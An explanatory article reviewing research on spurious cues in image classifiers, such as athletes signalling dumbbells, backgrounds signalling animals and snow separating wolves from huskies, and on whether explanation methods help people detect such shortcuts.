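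Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and US flags, without using a classifier to choose them. The robust network classified six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the canal scenes as gondolas and seven of the flags as flagpoles. So the mistake is common for these cues even when the photographs aren't selected for it, at least in a weak classifier. They did not repeat the test with athletes.

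They also tested cues by adding them to existing pictures. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) changed each picture as little as possible while raising the contribution of one labelled direction. It added graffiti to photographs of stone walls, and the robust network's answer changed from "stone wall" to "freight car". Since the rest of the picture stays nearly the same, this isolates the cue better than a new photograph does. However, the procedure also optimised directly for a higher class probability, so it may have added other evidence that people would not notice.

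### Subtracting the athlete

Once people have labelled a direction as spurious, its contribution to the score is a known number for every photograph, and a program can subtract it. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix. It subtracts the contribution only where it is positive:

$$z_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of labelled spurious directions for class $k$. The correction needs no retraining. An example with invented numbers shows its effect when the strongest rival class scores 5 and the constant $c_k$ is 3.

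| Photograph | Athlete direction | All other directions | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete with dumbbell | +4 | +4 | 11 | 7 |
| Athlete alone | +4 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| Dumbbell alone | −3 | +4 | 4 | 4 |

Without the correction, the classifier misclassifies the lone athlete as a dumbbell. The correction fixes this mistake by lowering the athlete's score below 5, while the photograph of an athlete holding a dumbbell still scores high enough. SpuFix never raises a score, so if the classifier missed a dumbbell because nobody was holding it, it will still miss it unless the rival class's score also falls. SpuFix also doesn't change the constant $c_k$, which includes the contribution from the average amount of athlete in the training photographs. It therefore addresses failures in the cue-only test but does little for failures in the removal test.

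On the robust network, it raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763. The AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes, and for "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of this loss as a good sign. In some test photographs labelled "puck" or "balance beam", the object isn't visible after cropping, and the network had classified these correctly only because of the players or gymnasts.

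For other networks, the program finds the direction in the last layer that varies most closely with the original contribution over the training photographs, and removes its positive part. The gains are much smaller. VOLO-D5 rose from 0.882 to 0.907, but the ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k rose only from 0.910 to 0.913, and the network trained on captioned pictures from 0.912 to 0.914. Stronger networks have less to gain, and the match between directions in two different networks is imperfect. The correction hardly changed accuracy.

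These results are somewhat circular, because the photographs were ranked for the test using the same contributions that SpuFix subtracts. The 30 photographs collected without the filter avoid this problem. On those, SpuFix cut the robust network's mistakes from 21 to 7. The network no longer labeled any of the flags as a flagpole, but it still labeled three of the ten feeders as hummingbirds.

### People as evidence for objects

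In about a third of the 100 classes, the labelled cue is a person or part of one. The cue is babies for "cradle" and "bath towel", a worker for "chain saw", and bent arms for "hair spray". The researchers picked these classes themselves, so the share is weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole.

People also become a cue for fish, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The tench, a freshwater fish, is a well-known example, and its cue in Spurious ImageNet is "humans". Two earlier projects identified fingers as evidence for this class. One was Brendel and Bethge's BagNets (2019), networks that add up evidence from small patches of a picture, ignoring how the patches fit together. Each patch has its own score, so anyone can see which ones counted towards "tench". The other was Summit (2019), a tool that maps the features a network combines to identify a class.

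Researchers have tested classifiers on both the cue without the racket and the racket without the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues show ten photographs of tennis players or courts with no racket. Four classifiers labelled all ten "racket", with reported confidence from 56 to 97 percent. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, compared photographs of tennis rackets with and without people and found that the classifier's accuracy differed by 45.4 percentage points between the two groups. A player can therefore be enough to trigger the class, and a racket without a player is often missed. The two results come from different classifiers, so they don't prove that any single one makes both mistakes. For the dumbbell, the photographs of athletes provide only the first kind of evidence, the cue without the object.

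Networks trained on the same photographs don't always treat people the same way. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) developed a method for finding such differences. They cut photographs of a class into patches and group the patches that produce similar activity in one network. Each group is a "concept", such as a blue jay's tail or the sky behind it. They then use a second network's activity to try to predict how strongly each patch expresses the concept. If the prediction fails, the second network represents the concept poorly or not at all.

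When Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two networks on "barbell", the networks' concepts differed in whether they included people. This qualifies the conclusion that the training set is the main cause. The training photographs let a network use people as evidence for a barbell, but how closely it associates the two also depends on the network. Because a difference in concepts need not change the classification, Kondapaneni and colleagues also replace one network's concept values with those predicted from the other network and check whether the classification changes.

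### Why an earlier search missed the athlete

Singla and Feizi (2021) ran a large search for such cues in ImageNet before Spurious ImageNet did. Their paper, *Salient ImageNet*, also used the last layer of a robust network, but it examined individual neurons instead of directions. They ranked the neurons by average contribution to the class score and kept the top five for each class. For each neuron, five paid online workers looked at the photographs that activated it most, with heatmaps, and judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 features across 232 classes as spurious.

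The heatmaps also made a kind of removal test possible. If $m$ is a heatmap with values from 0 to 1 and $z$ is random noise, the altered photograph is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The noise falls mainly on the highlighted region, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ people can still see what is there. For "Band Aid", noise on the fingers reduced a standard ResNet50's accuracy by 41.5 percentage points on the 65 photographs tested. For "drake", noise on spurious regions such as the water cost at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one part of the bird cost at most 4.6.

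Background regions are often larger and so receive more noise in total, which makes the comparison not quite fair. Singla and Feizi repeated it with roughly equal amounts of noise and report similar trends, but their figures for individual birds are mixed. For the drake, noise on a spurious feature still lowers accuracy by about 46 points, against 17 or less for a core one. For the coucal the difference reverses, and noise on a core feature lowers accuracy by about 42 points, against 28 for a spurious one. Some of the most striking differences in the first comparison may therefore reflect the size of the region more than its importance to the network.

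Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them, nearly twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found. But the extended Salient ImageNet lists no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "dumbbell" and "hummingbird".

Singla and colleagues counted any feature outside the object, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues wanted features that trigger the class on their own and set stricter conditions, which explains their lower total. The ranking more likely explains why they also found cues that the larger search had missed. A cue that appears in only some of the training photographs adds little to the average contribution, but it makes the photographs differ from each other, and neural PCA picks out such differences. When Neuhaus and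 colleagues applied both methods to the same network, the top five neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar photographs and missed the feeder, while one of the top five directions captured it.

The workers' votes were another source of error. For "groom", four of the five neurons responded to nearly the same photographs, but the majority called three of them spurious and one core. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, and they suggested that a thorough search might need more than five neurons per class. The missing entry for "dumbbell" means only that none of five neurons, out of 2,048, looked spurious to most of the workers. The athlete cue may have been spread over several neurons that each ranked too low to be included.

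## Cows on beaches: backgrounds as evidence for objects

Many objects are usually photographed in a typical place, just as dumbbells are often photographed with athletes and hummingbirds with feeders. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial labelling service returned for three photographs of cows. For the photograph in a pasture, the top labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels for the third photograph, also taken by the water, included "mammal" but not "cow".

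These are removal tests in which the pasture is the cue removed, but three hand-picked photographs can't show how often the failure occurs or whether the beach caused it.

### The same animals in front of new cameras

Beery and colleagues ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by heat or motion. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, and no photographer frames the animal. The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as "coyote" and "bird". They trained a network on 13,553 pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days. They tested it at familiar locations with pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and at new locations with pictures from nine other cameras.

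| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping out most of the scenery roughly halved the error everywhere, but the error was still more than twice as high at new cameras than at familiar ones. Cropping should have closed most of that gap if scenery were the only cause. The crops still contain some background, but a new camera also changes the angle, distance and lighting (some cameras use infrared and others a white flash). The experiment therefore measures the overall effect on error of moving to a new place, and the background is only part of that effect.

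The researchers found a similar overall mix of species in the two test sets, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the gap. Training on more pictures from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy on cropped animals at new cameras, which was 80.6 percent with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0 percent with half and 83.4 percent with all of them.

Detectors, which draw a box around each animal, lost much less performance at new cameras, with average precision falling from about 77 to about 71 percent. One likely reason is that they also learn from boxes marking where the animal is. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) made use of this in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* by running a general animal detector first and then training a small classifier for each new region. The 2018 pictures are still used as a test, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which pairs them with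 pictures from the African savanna.

### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

An experimenter can separate the background's effect from that of other changes by keeping the object's pixels and replacing the rest. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. An algorithm cut out each object, and the researchers pasted it onto a background from another photograph. To test the background alone, they covered the rectangle around the object with a strip of the surrounding scenery.

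The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs from the nine classes. Random guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

| Test picture | What it isolates | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Normal performance | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | Damage from cutting and pasting | 82.3% | 89.9% |
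| Object on a background from a random class | Recognition without help from the background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | Evidence in the background | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The difference between the second and third rows measures how much each network relies on the background, because both kinds of picture went through the same editing. It is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing the original photographs with the random-background pictures would have given a difference of about 20 points for both networks, much of it caused by the editing.

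Xiao and colleagues also tested deliberately misleading backgrounds, where every object of a class stood in front of scenery from one particular wrong class. They compared an ordinary network with one they trained on random backgrounds. The ordinary network's accuracy was 17.3 points lower than the other network's on random backgrounds and 22.3 points lower on misleading ones. The other network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points between test sets, so the ordinary network's accuracy must have been between 1.2 and 8.8 points lower on misleading backgrounds than on random ones.

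For 87.5 percent of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most harmful background for each object. They also estimate that the ordinary network needed the background to classify about 35 percent of the photographs correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every photograph that the network classified correctly when unedited but incorrectly with a random background, and some of those mistakes come from the editing.

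Networks trained only on pictures without objects reached about 40 to 50 percent accuracy, which shows that the scenery contains information about the class. The 43.6 percent in the table shows that a network also picks up this information from ordinary photographs, where it could learn from the object instead. But the covered box also reveals the object's size and proportions. A network trained only on objects against black still reached about 23 percent on the background-only pictures, so the ImageNet network's 17.8 percent may have little to do with scenery.

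More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds also misled them less. The results therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. From the weakest to the strongest network trained on the nine classes, accuracy on the background alone rose from 41.5 to 45.7 percent, while the accuracy lost with a random background fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points. The ImageNet networks follow the same trend less regularly. Both changes can occur together if the object's contribution to the score grows faster than the background's.

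Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced reliance on backgrounds. Splitting nine classes into 144 narrower ones lowered the loss by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs made no noticeable difference. This doesn't contradict Neuhaus and colleagues' explanation for the advantage of ImageNet-21k, because the narrower classes only subdivided the nine and did not name the cues themselves.

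Newer segmentation models cut out objects much more cleanly. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used them in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* to mask the background before classification, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 images with random backgrounds came close to 100 percent. A modern network can therefore nearly always classify an object without its background. In practice, a program must also decide which segment is the object, and one of the study's two selection methods uses the correct label to do so.

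A blank background can itself cause errors in a network that wasn't trained on such images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition and semantic distance, places objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds so that a problem caused by one of them isn't mistaken for an effect of removing the scenery.

### Ice bears on grass

Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. The best known is CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "A photo of ice bear" and picks the closest.

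In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP models. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the photographs. For each of 45 animals, they kept the backgrounds on which this model did best and worst. The model recognised 97.62 percent of ice bears on snow but only 70.91 percent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76 percent against the sky to 41.84 percent in trees.

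| Model | Training data | Easier backgrounds | Harder backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the backgrounds | 400 million captioned pictures | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million captioned pictures | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion captioned pictures | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
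| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Careful filtering of the data and larger networks reduced the drop, but five times as much data of the same kind hardly did. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds, but they chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model had trouble with them, which biases the comparison against CLIP. A test built around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers can give the opposite ranking. In *From What to How* (2025), CLIP was more robust than ordinary linear classifiers on a set of distracting pictures that included 50 of the spurious features from Neuhaus and colleagues. Neither result establishes which kind of model relies more on incidental cues in general. The ImageNet models' drops of 8 to 20 points are still informative, because the photographs were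 not selected to fool those models.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, doubt that CounterAnimal mainly measures the effect of backgrounds. Photographs of flamingos in water and in the sky, for example, also differ in pose. The researchers hid groups of similar patches from a CLIP model, one group at a time, to find the region that supported each answer. The model misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy photographs and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. But the background supported the wrong answer in only 6.23 and 7.26 percent of those errors, or about 2.0 and 3.4 percent of all the photographs. By this count, backgrounds account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

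This count is probably too low, because the method looks for the region that supports the wrong answer and so misses errors caused by the absence of a background that the model needed. Suppose a model needs snow in the image to score "ice bear" above "brown bear". When it sees an ice bear on grass, it answers "brown bear", and the region that supports that answer is the animal. The method would record a confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused the error.

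The COVAR test changes the background directly. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, and a CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. When the object was smaller, the share of errors based on the background roughly doubled for most of the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, and it reached 50.7 percent for one. It remained at about 30 percent even for the largest models. The editing may have altered the objects as well as their surroundings, so the 23.8-point drop may not be due to the background alone.

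### Noise on the object or on its surroundings

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left each photograph in place and added random noise either to the object or to everything else. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

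$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

A network that is 80 percent accurate with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy object has an average accuracy of 0.7 and an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS can be used to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object.

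ResNets with adversarial training, like the robust ResNet50 of the previous section, had the lowest values. This was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easy to fool. These networks were also among those that lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds grey. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) used a different measure on 89 models and also ranked adversarially trained ResNets last.

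The searches by Neuhaus and colleagues and by Singla and Feizi both used a robust network of this kind, so their lists may overstate how much other networks use each cue. The photographs in Spurious ImageNet are less affected, because three of the four classifiers used to filter them were ordinary networks.

CLIP models also had lower foreground sensitivity than models trained on labels, in line with the CounterAnimal results. In a small example from Singla and colleagues, adding noise to a background region of loggerhead turtle images lowered accuracy by 53.8 points for a CLIP ViT-B/32, 30.8 for a ViT-B/32 trained on labels, and 73.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

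How much a model relies on the background also depends on the class. Many networks were more sensitive to the background than to the object for ships, which usually appear with water, and for birds, which usually appear with branches. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, classes with large gaps for one model tended to have large gaps for another, with an average correlation of 0.69.

### Weeds, leaves and bare soil

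Background cues matter in farming because a sprayer that recognises soil instead of weeds will fail in the next field. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of convolutional network on each of eight plant datasets, then tested the networks on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the corners and centre of the test pictures. Average accuracy was above chance on six datasets, and at least 10 points above chance on four of those.

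Part of this accuracy comes from uneven class sizes rather than from backgrounds. On DeepWeeds, which has nine classes, the patches gave 51.7 percent accuracy, where chance is 11.1 percent. But a network can reach such a figure by giving every patch the most common label. Its recall, averaged over the classes, would then be one ninth, and the measured value was close to that. When Dalal and colleagues tested equal numbers from every class, accuracy on DeepWeeds fell to about chance. On the two-class WeedCrop set, two of the four networks fell to chance, 50 percent, while the other two stayed above it.

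The effect held up best on OpenSprayer, a two-class set of pictures from a spraying platform. Accuracy was 70.2 percent on patches and 93.4 percent on whole pictures, and balancing the classes reduced patch accuracy only modestly. Some of the centre patches may show part of a plant, but the corner patches mostly don't.

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi tested 48,013 pairs of a hidden unit and a measurable property of the patches, such as edges or texture. In 27.4 percent of the pairs, the property was also associated with the unit's activity on new pictures. These pairs were not more common where the networks relied more on context, and cassava, one of the four datasets with the strongest effect, had the lowest rate. Finding a unit that responds to soil texture doesn't establish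 that the network relies on that texture, because the unit affects the answer only if later layers give it weight.

The same paper mentions an earlier model, trained on only eight background pixels from each PlantVillage picture, that was right 49 percent of the time, with chance at 2.6 percent. Dalal and colleagues' networks, trained on whole PlantVillage pictures, reached 12.9 percent on patches, with chance at 6.7 percent. The two tests used different numbers of classes, and enlarging a tiny patch makes it look unlike any training picture. Still, the contrast suggests that a background can contain far more information about the label than a network uses when the leaf is also visible.

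### When the background is good evidence

Cows really are more common in pastures than on beaches, and people use scenes to recognise objects too. A classifier that ignored this would throw away information. Probability theory gives the right amount of influence. If the animal's appearance doesn't depend on the scene, then

$$\text{odds}(\text{cow} \mid \text{shape, scene}) = \text{odds}(\text{cow} \mid \text{scene}) \times \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{cow})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{no cow})}$$

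Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of pasture photographs and 0.1 percent of beach photographs contain a cow. A blurred shape might be 50 times as likely when a cow is present as when one is absent, and a clear view 100,000 times as likely.

| Scene | Probability of a cow, blurred shape | Probability of a cow, clear view |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Beach | 5% | 99% |

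The scene should decide how a classifier labels a blurred object, but it should hardly matter when the object is clear. The objection therefore holds for small, dark or half-hidden objects, and some of the extra reliance on background that Agarwal and colleagues found for small objects may be sensible. It doesn't apply when a classifier misses a plainly visible cow. Xiao and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet, where people can recognise most of the objects without the background.

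The calculation also assumes that the 20 percent and the 0.1 percent still apply where the classifier is used. Each camera in the 2018 study had its own mix of species, so a network that associates one clearing with bobcats is using good evidence as long as the camera stays there. The association may help a biologist who only sorts next month's pictures from the same cameras. At a new camera, a similar-looking clearing may have no bobcats, and the same association causes mistakes. It also helps least when an animal is outside its usual surroundings, and Beery and colleagues note that rare and novel events are often the ones that matter most.

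## The husky in the snow: what people conclude when they see the cue

The best-known example of a background cue is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it to test whether people stop trusting a bad classifier once they see which part of the picture it used.

### A classifier made bad on purpose

Ribeiro and his co-authors "intentionally" trained a bad classifier, picking 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) to the output of an early layer of Inception, Google's ImageNet network. Early layers respond mostly to colours, edges and simple textures, so this design probably made snow easier to learn than the shape of a head. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf"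 if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that showed which parts had led to each answer, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

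| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped students identify the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret, because no comparison group answered twice without explanations, and hearing the same question again may suggest that something is wrong. The students also never rated a good classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good classifier too. Students could also have guessed the snow rule from the ten photographs, since both of the classifier's mistakes fit it. Almost half the students had named snow before seeing any explanation, though all of them had other guesses as well.

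### How LIME finds the snow

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that the same paper introduced. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches turned grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
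4. Fit a simple model that predicts this probability from the list of visible patches, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights.

Let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in a copy $z$, and let $f(z)$ be the classifier's probability for that copy. LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

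$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast a copy's weight falls with distance. The model $g$ may use only a limited number of patches, so that a person can understand the result.

An example with two patches and invented probabilities of "wolf" shows what the weights can and can't distinguish. The linear model includes a constant, and its fit counts a copy with one grey patch half as much as the original and a copy with two grey patches a quarter as much.

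| Visible patches | Snow decides | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Snow only | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Animal only | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Fitted weight of the snow* | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| *Fitted weight of the animal* | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The explanation highlights the snow for the first classifier. For the other two, it highlights the snow and the animal equally, although one classifier misses wolves on grass and the other detects wolves in empty snowfields. Someone who sees only the highlighted patches can't tell these failures apart. The recorded probabilities do separate them, because the second and third rows are a rough cue-only test and removal test, though a half-grey picture looks unlike any photograph.

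Ribeiro and colleagues point out another limit. A classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" uses the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can explain.

### How the experiment became an accident

People often retell the wolf story as a discovery. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay mainly about a probably untrue story of a network that learned the weather instead of tanks, quotes a 2017 article in which a network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves "learned incorrectly". The essay then corrects the article using the original paper. Even UCI, where Singh taught, reported after one of his talks that a student's classifier had "seemed to work—at first". The story also appears in the instructions for a later user study. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read that a model "mistakenly learns"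 to associate snow with wolves because most of its training pictures "happened to" include snow.

The experiment doesn't show that classifiers trained on ordinary photographs of wolves rely on snow, because the researchers removed every counterexample. It also doesn't show that LIME can uncover an unexpected flaw, because the researchers knew about the snow from the start.

The same paper has a better example of an unplanned flaw, in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3 percent. A version trained without many of these words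 did worse on the test posts, at 88.6 percent, but better on the web pages, at 69.0 percent.

### When nobody suspects the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also built a background cue into their training images. They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97 percent accurate when shown only the backgrounds, with no animal present. They explained its answers with heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the answer. Heatmaps are often computed from the same gradient that class visualisation uses. These heatmaps marked the background.

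In their user study, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three heatmaps were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on planted backgrounds. Most participants said that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on partly wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and their main reason was that its answers were wrong. The abstract's conclusion that people "fail to identify defective models" with heatmaps is too strong for the model that relied on backgrounds, since two of its three medians were two points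 lower than the sound model's.

In these experiments the cue was in plain view. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the person checking a model doesn't know what to look for, like an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee X-rays that relies on a hospital's tag. They planted a tag, a stripe or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a model used the cue, they measured

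$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the cue}\mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}\bigr)$$

where $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared the heatmaps with a mask that covered only the cue, counting similarity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious models' heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, so someone who already suspects the tag can see it. But the normal models' heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 there, although these models ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81, nearly as high as the spurious models' 0.71 to 0.88. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. For the blurred background,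 no method scored above 0.35, even on models that relied on it.

The accompanying study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received a warning about possible spurious cues and the other did not. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class score responds to a chosen concept, and some saw the training pictures that most influenced an answer. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

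| Shown with the model's answers | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that participants doubted the model but didn't detect the problem. Seeing influential training pictures lowered the normal model's rating just as much. The ratings are also noisy, since participants who had a warning but no explanations preferred the spurious model to the normal one.

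Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that people may fail to see information that the explanations do contain. They used a second classifier, instead of a person, to decide from an explanation whether a model was spurious. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 140 models and judged the other 60. Its accuracy was 72 to 83 percent with heatmaps and 80 to 89 percent with influential training pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Heatmaps for pictures from the cue's class gave 84 to 90 percent even when the cue itself was missing.

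This shows that the explanations contain useful information, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The second classifier was trained on 70 correctly labeled models that relied on the cue it had to detect. An engineer who has one model and doesn't already suspect a problem has nothing to compare it with.

Sometimes the cue a model relies on is missing from the picture that needs explaining, so a heatmap of that picture can't mark it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model relied on a red patch in training photographs of sheep and mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. The paper proposes finding the training picture that most influenced the answer and computing the heatmap for that picture, where the patch is visible.

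Neural PCA and UNBOX search for cues without starting from a list of suspected cues, instead of explaining one photograph at a time. For "daisy", for instance, Carnemolla and colleagues found that a classifier focused on background vegetation instead of the shape of the flower. A person still has to recognise that such a result is a problem.

### When a repeated background doesn't look like a fault

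In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people recognise the problem. They showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, which a simulated AI had labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous". To explain each label, they showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five shared a feature with the scene, this implied that the AI had used that feature. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100.

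| Feature | Repeated in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background had no bearing on the danger, so participants should have given lower ratings when it stayed the same. On average, their ratings did not differ significantly between repeated and varied backgrounds. Forty of the 59 rated the two cases within five points of each other, 14 preferred the repeated background, and five preferred a varied one. When the distance from the tracks varied, participants even favoured a repeated background. Yet an instruction video had warned them that pictures could be too similar, raising doubts about whether the AI would recognise other scenes.

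Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, whether the pictures showed what matters for danger, and ignored the background because it didn't matter to them. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and inferring a cue from repetition is harder than seeing it highlighted. But the repetition was unusually obvious. A real model might respond to sunny weather or countryside, and then no two pictures would share exactly the same scene.

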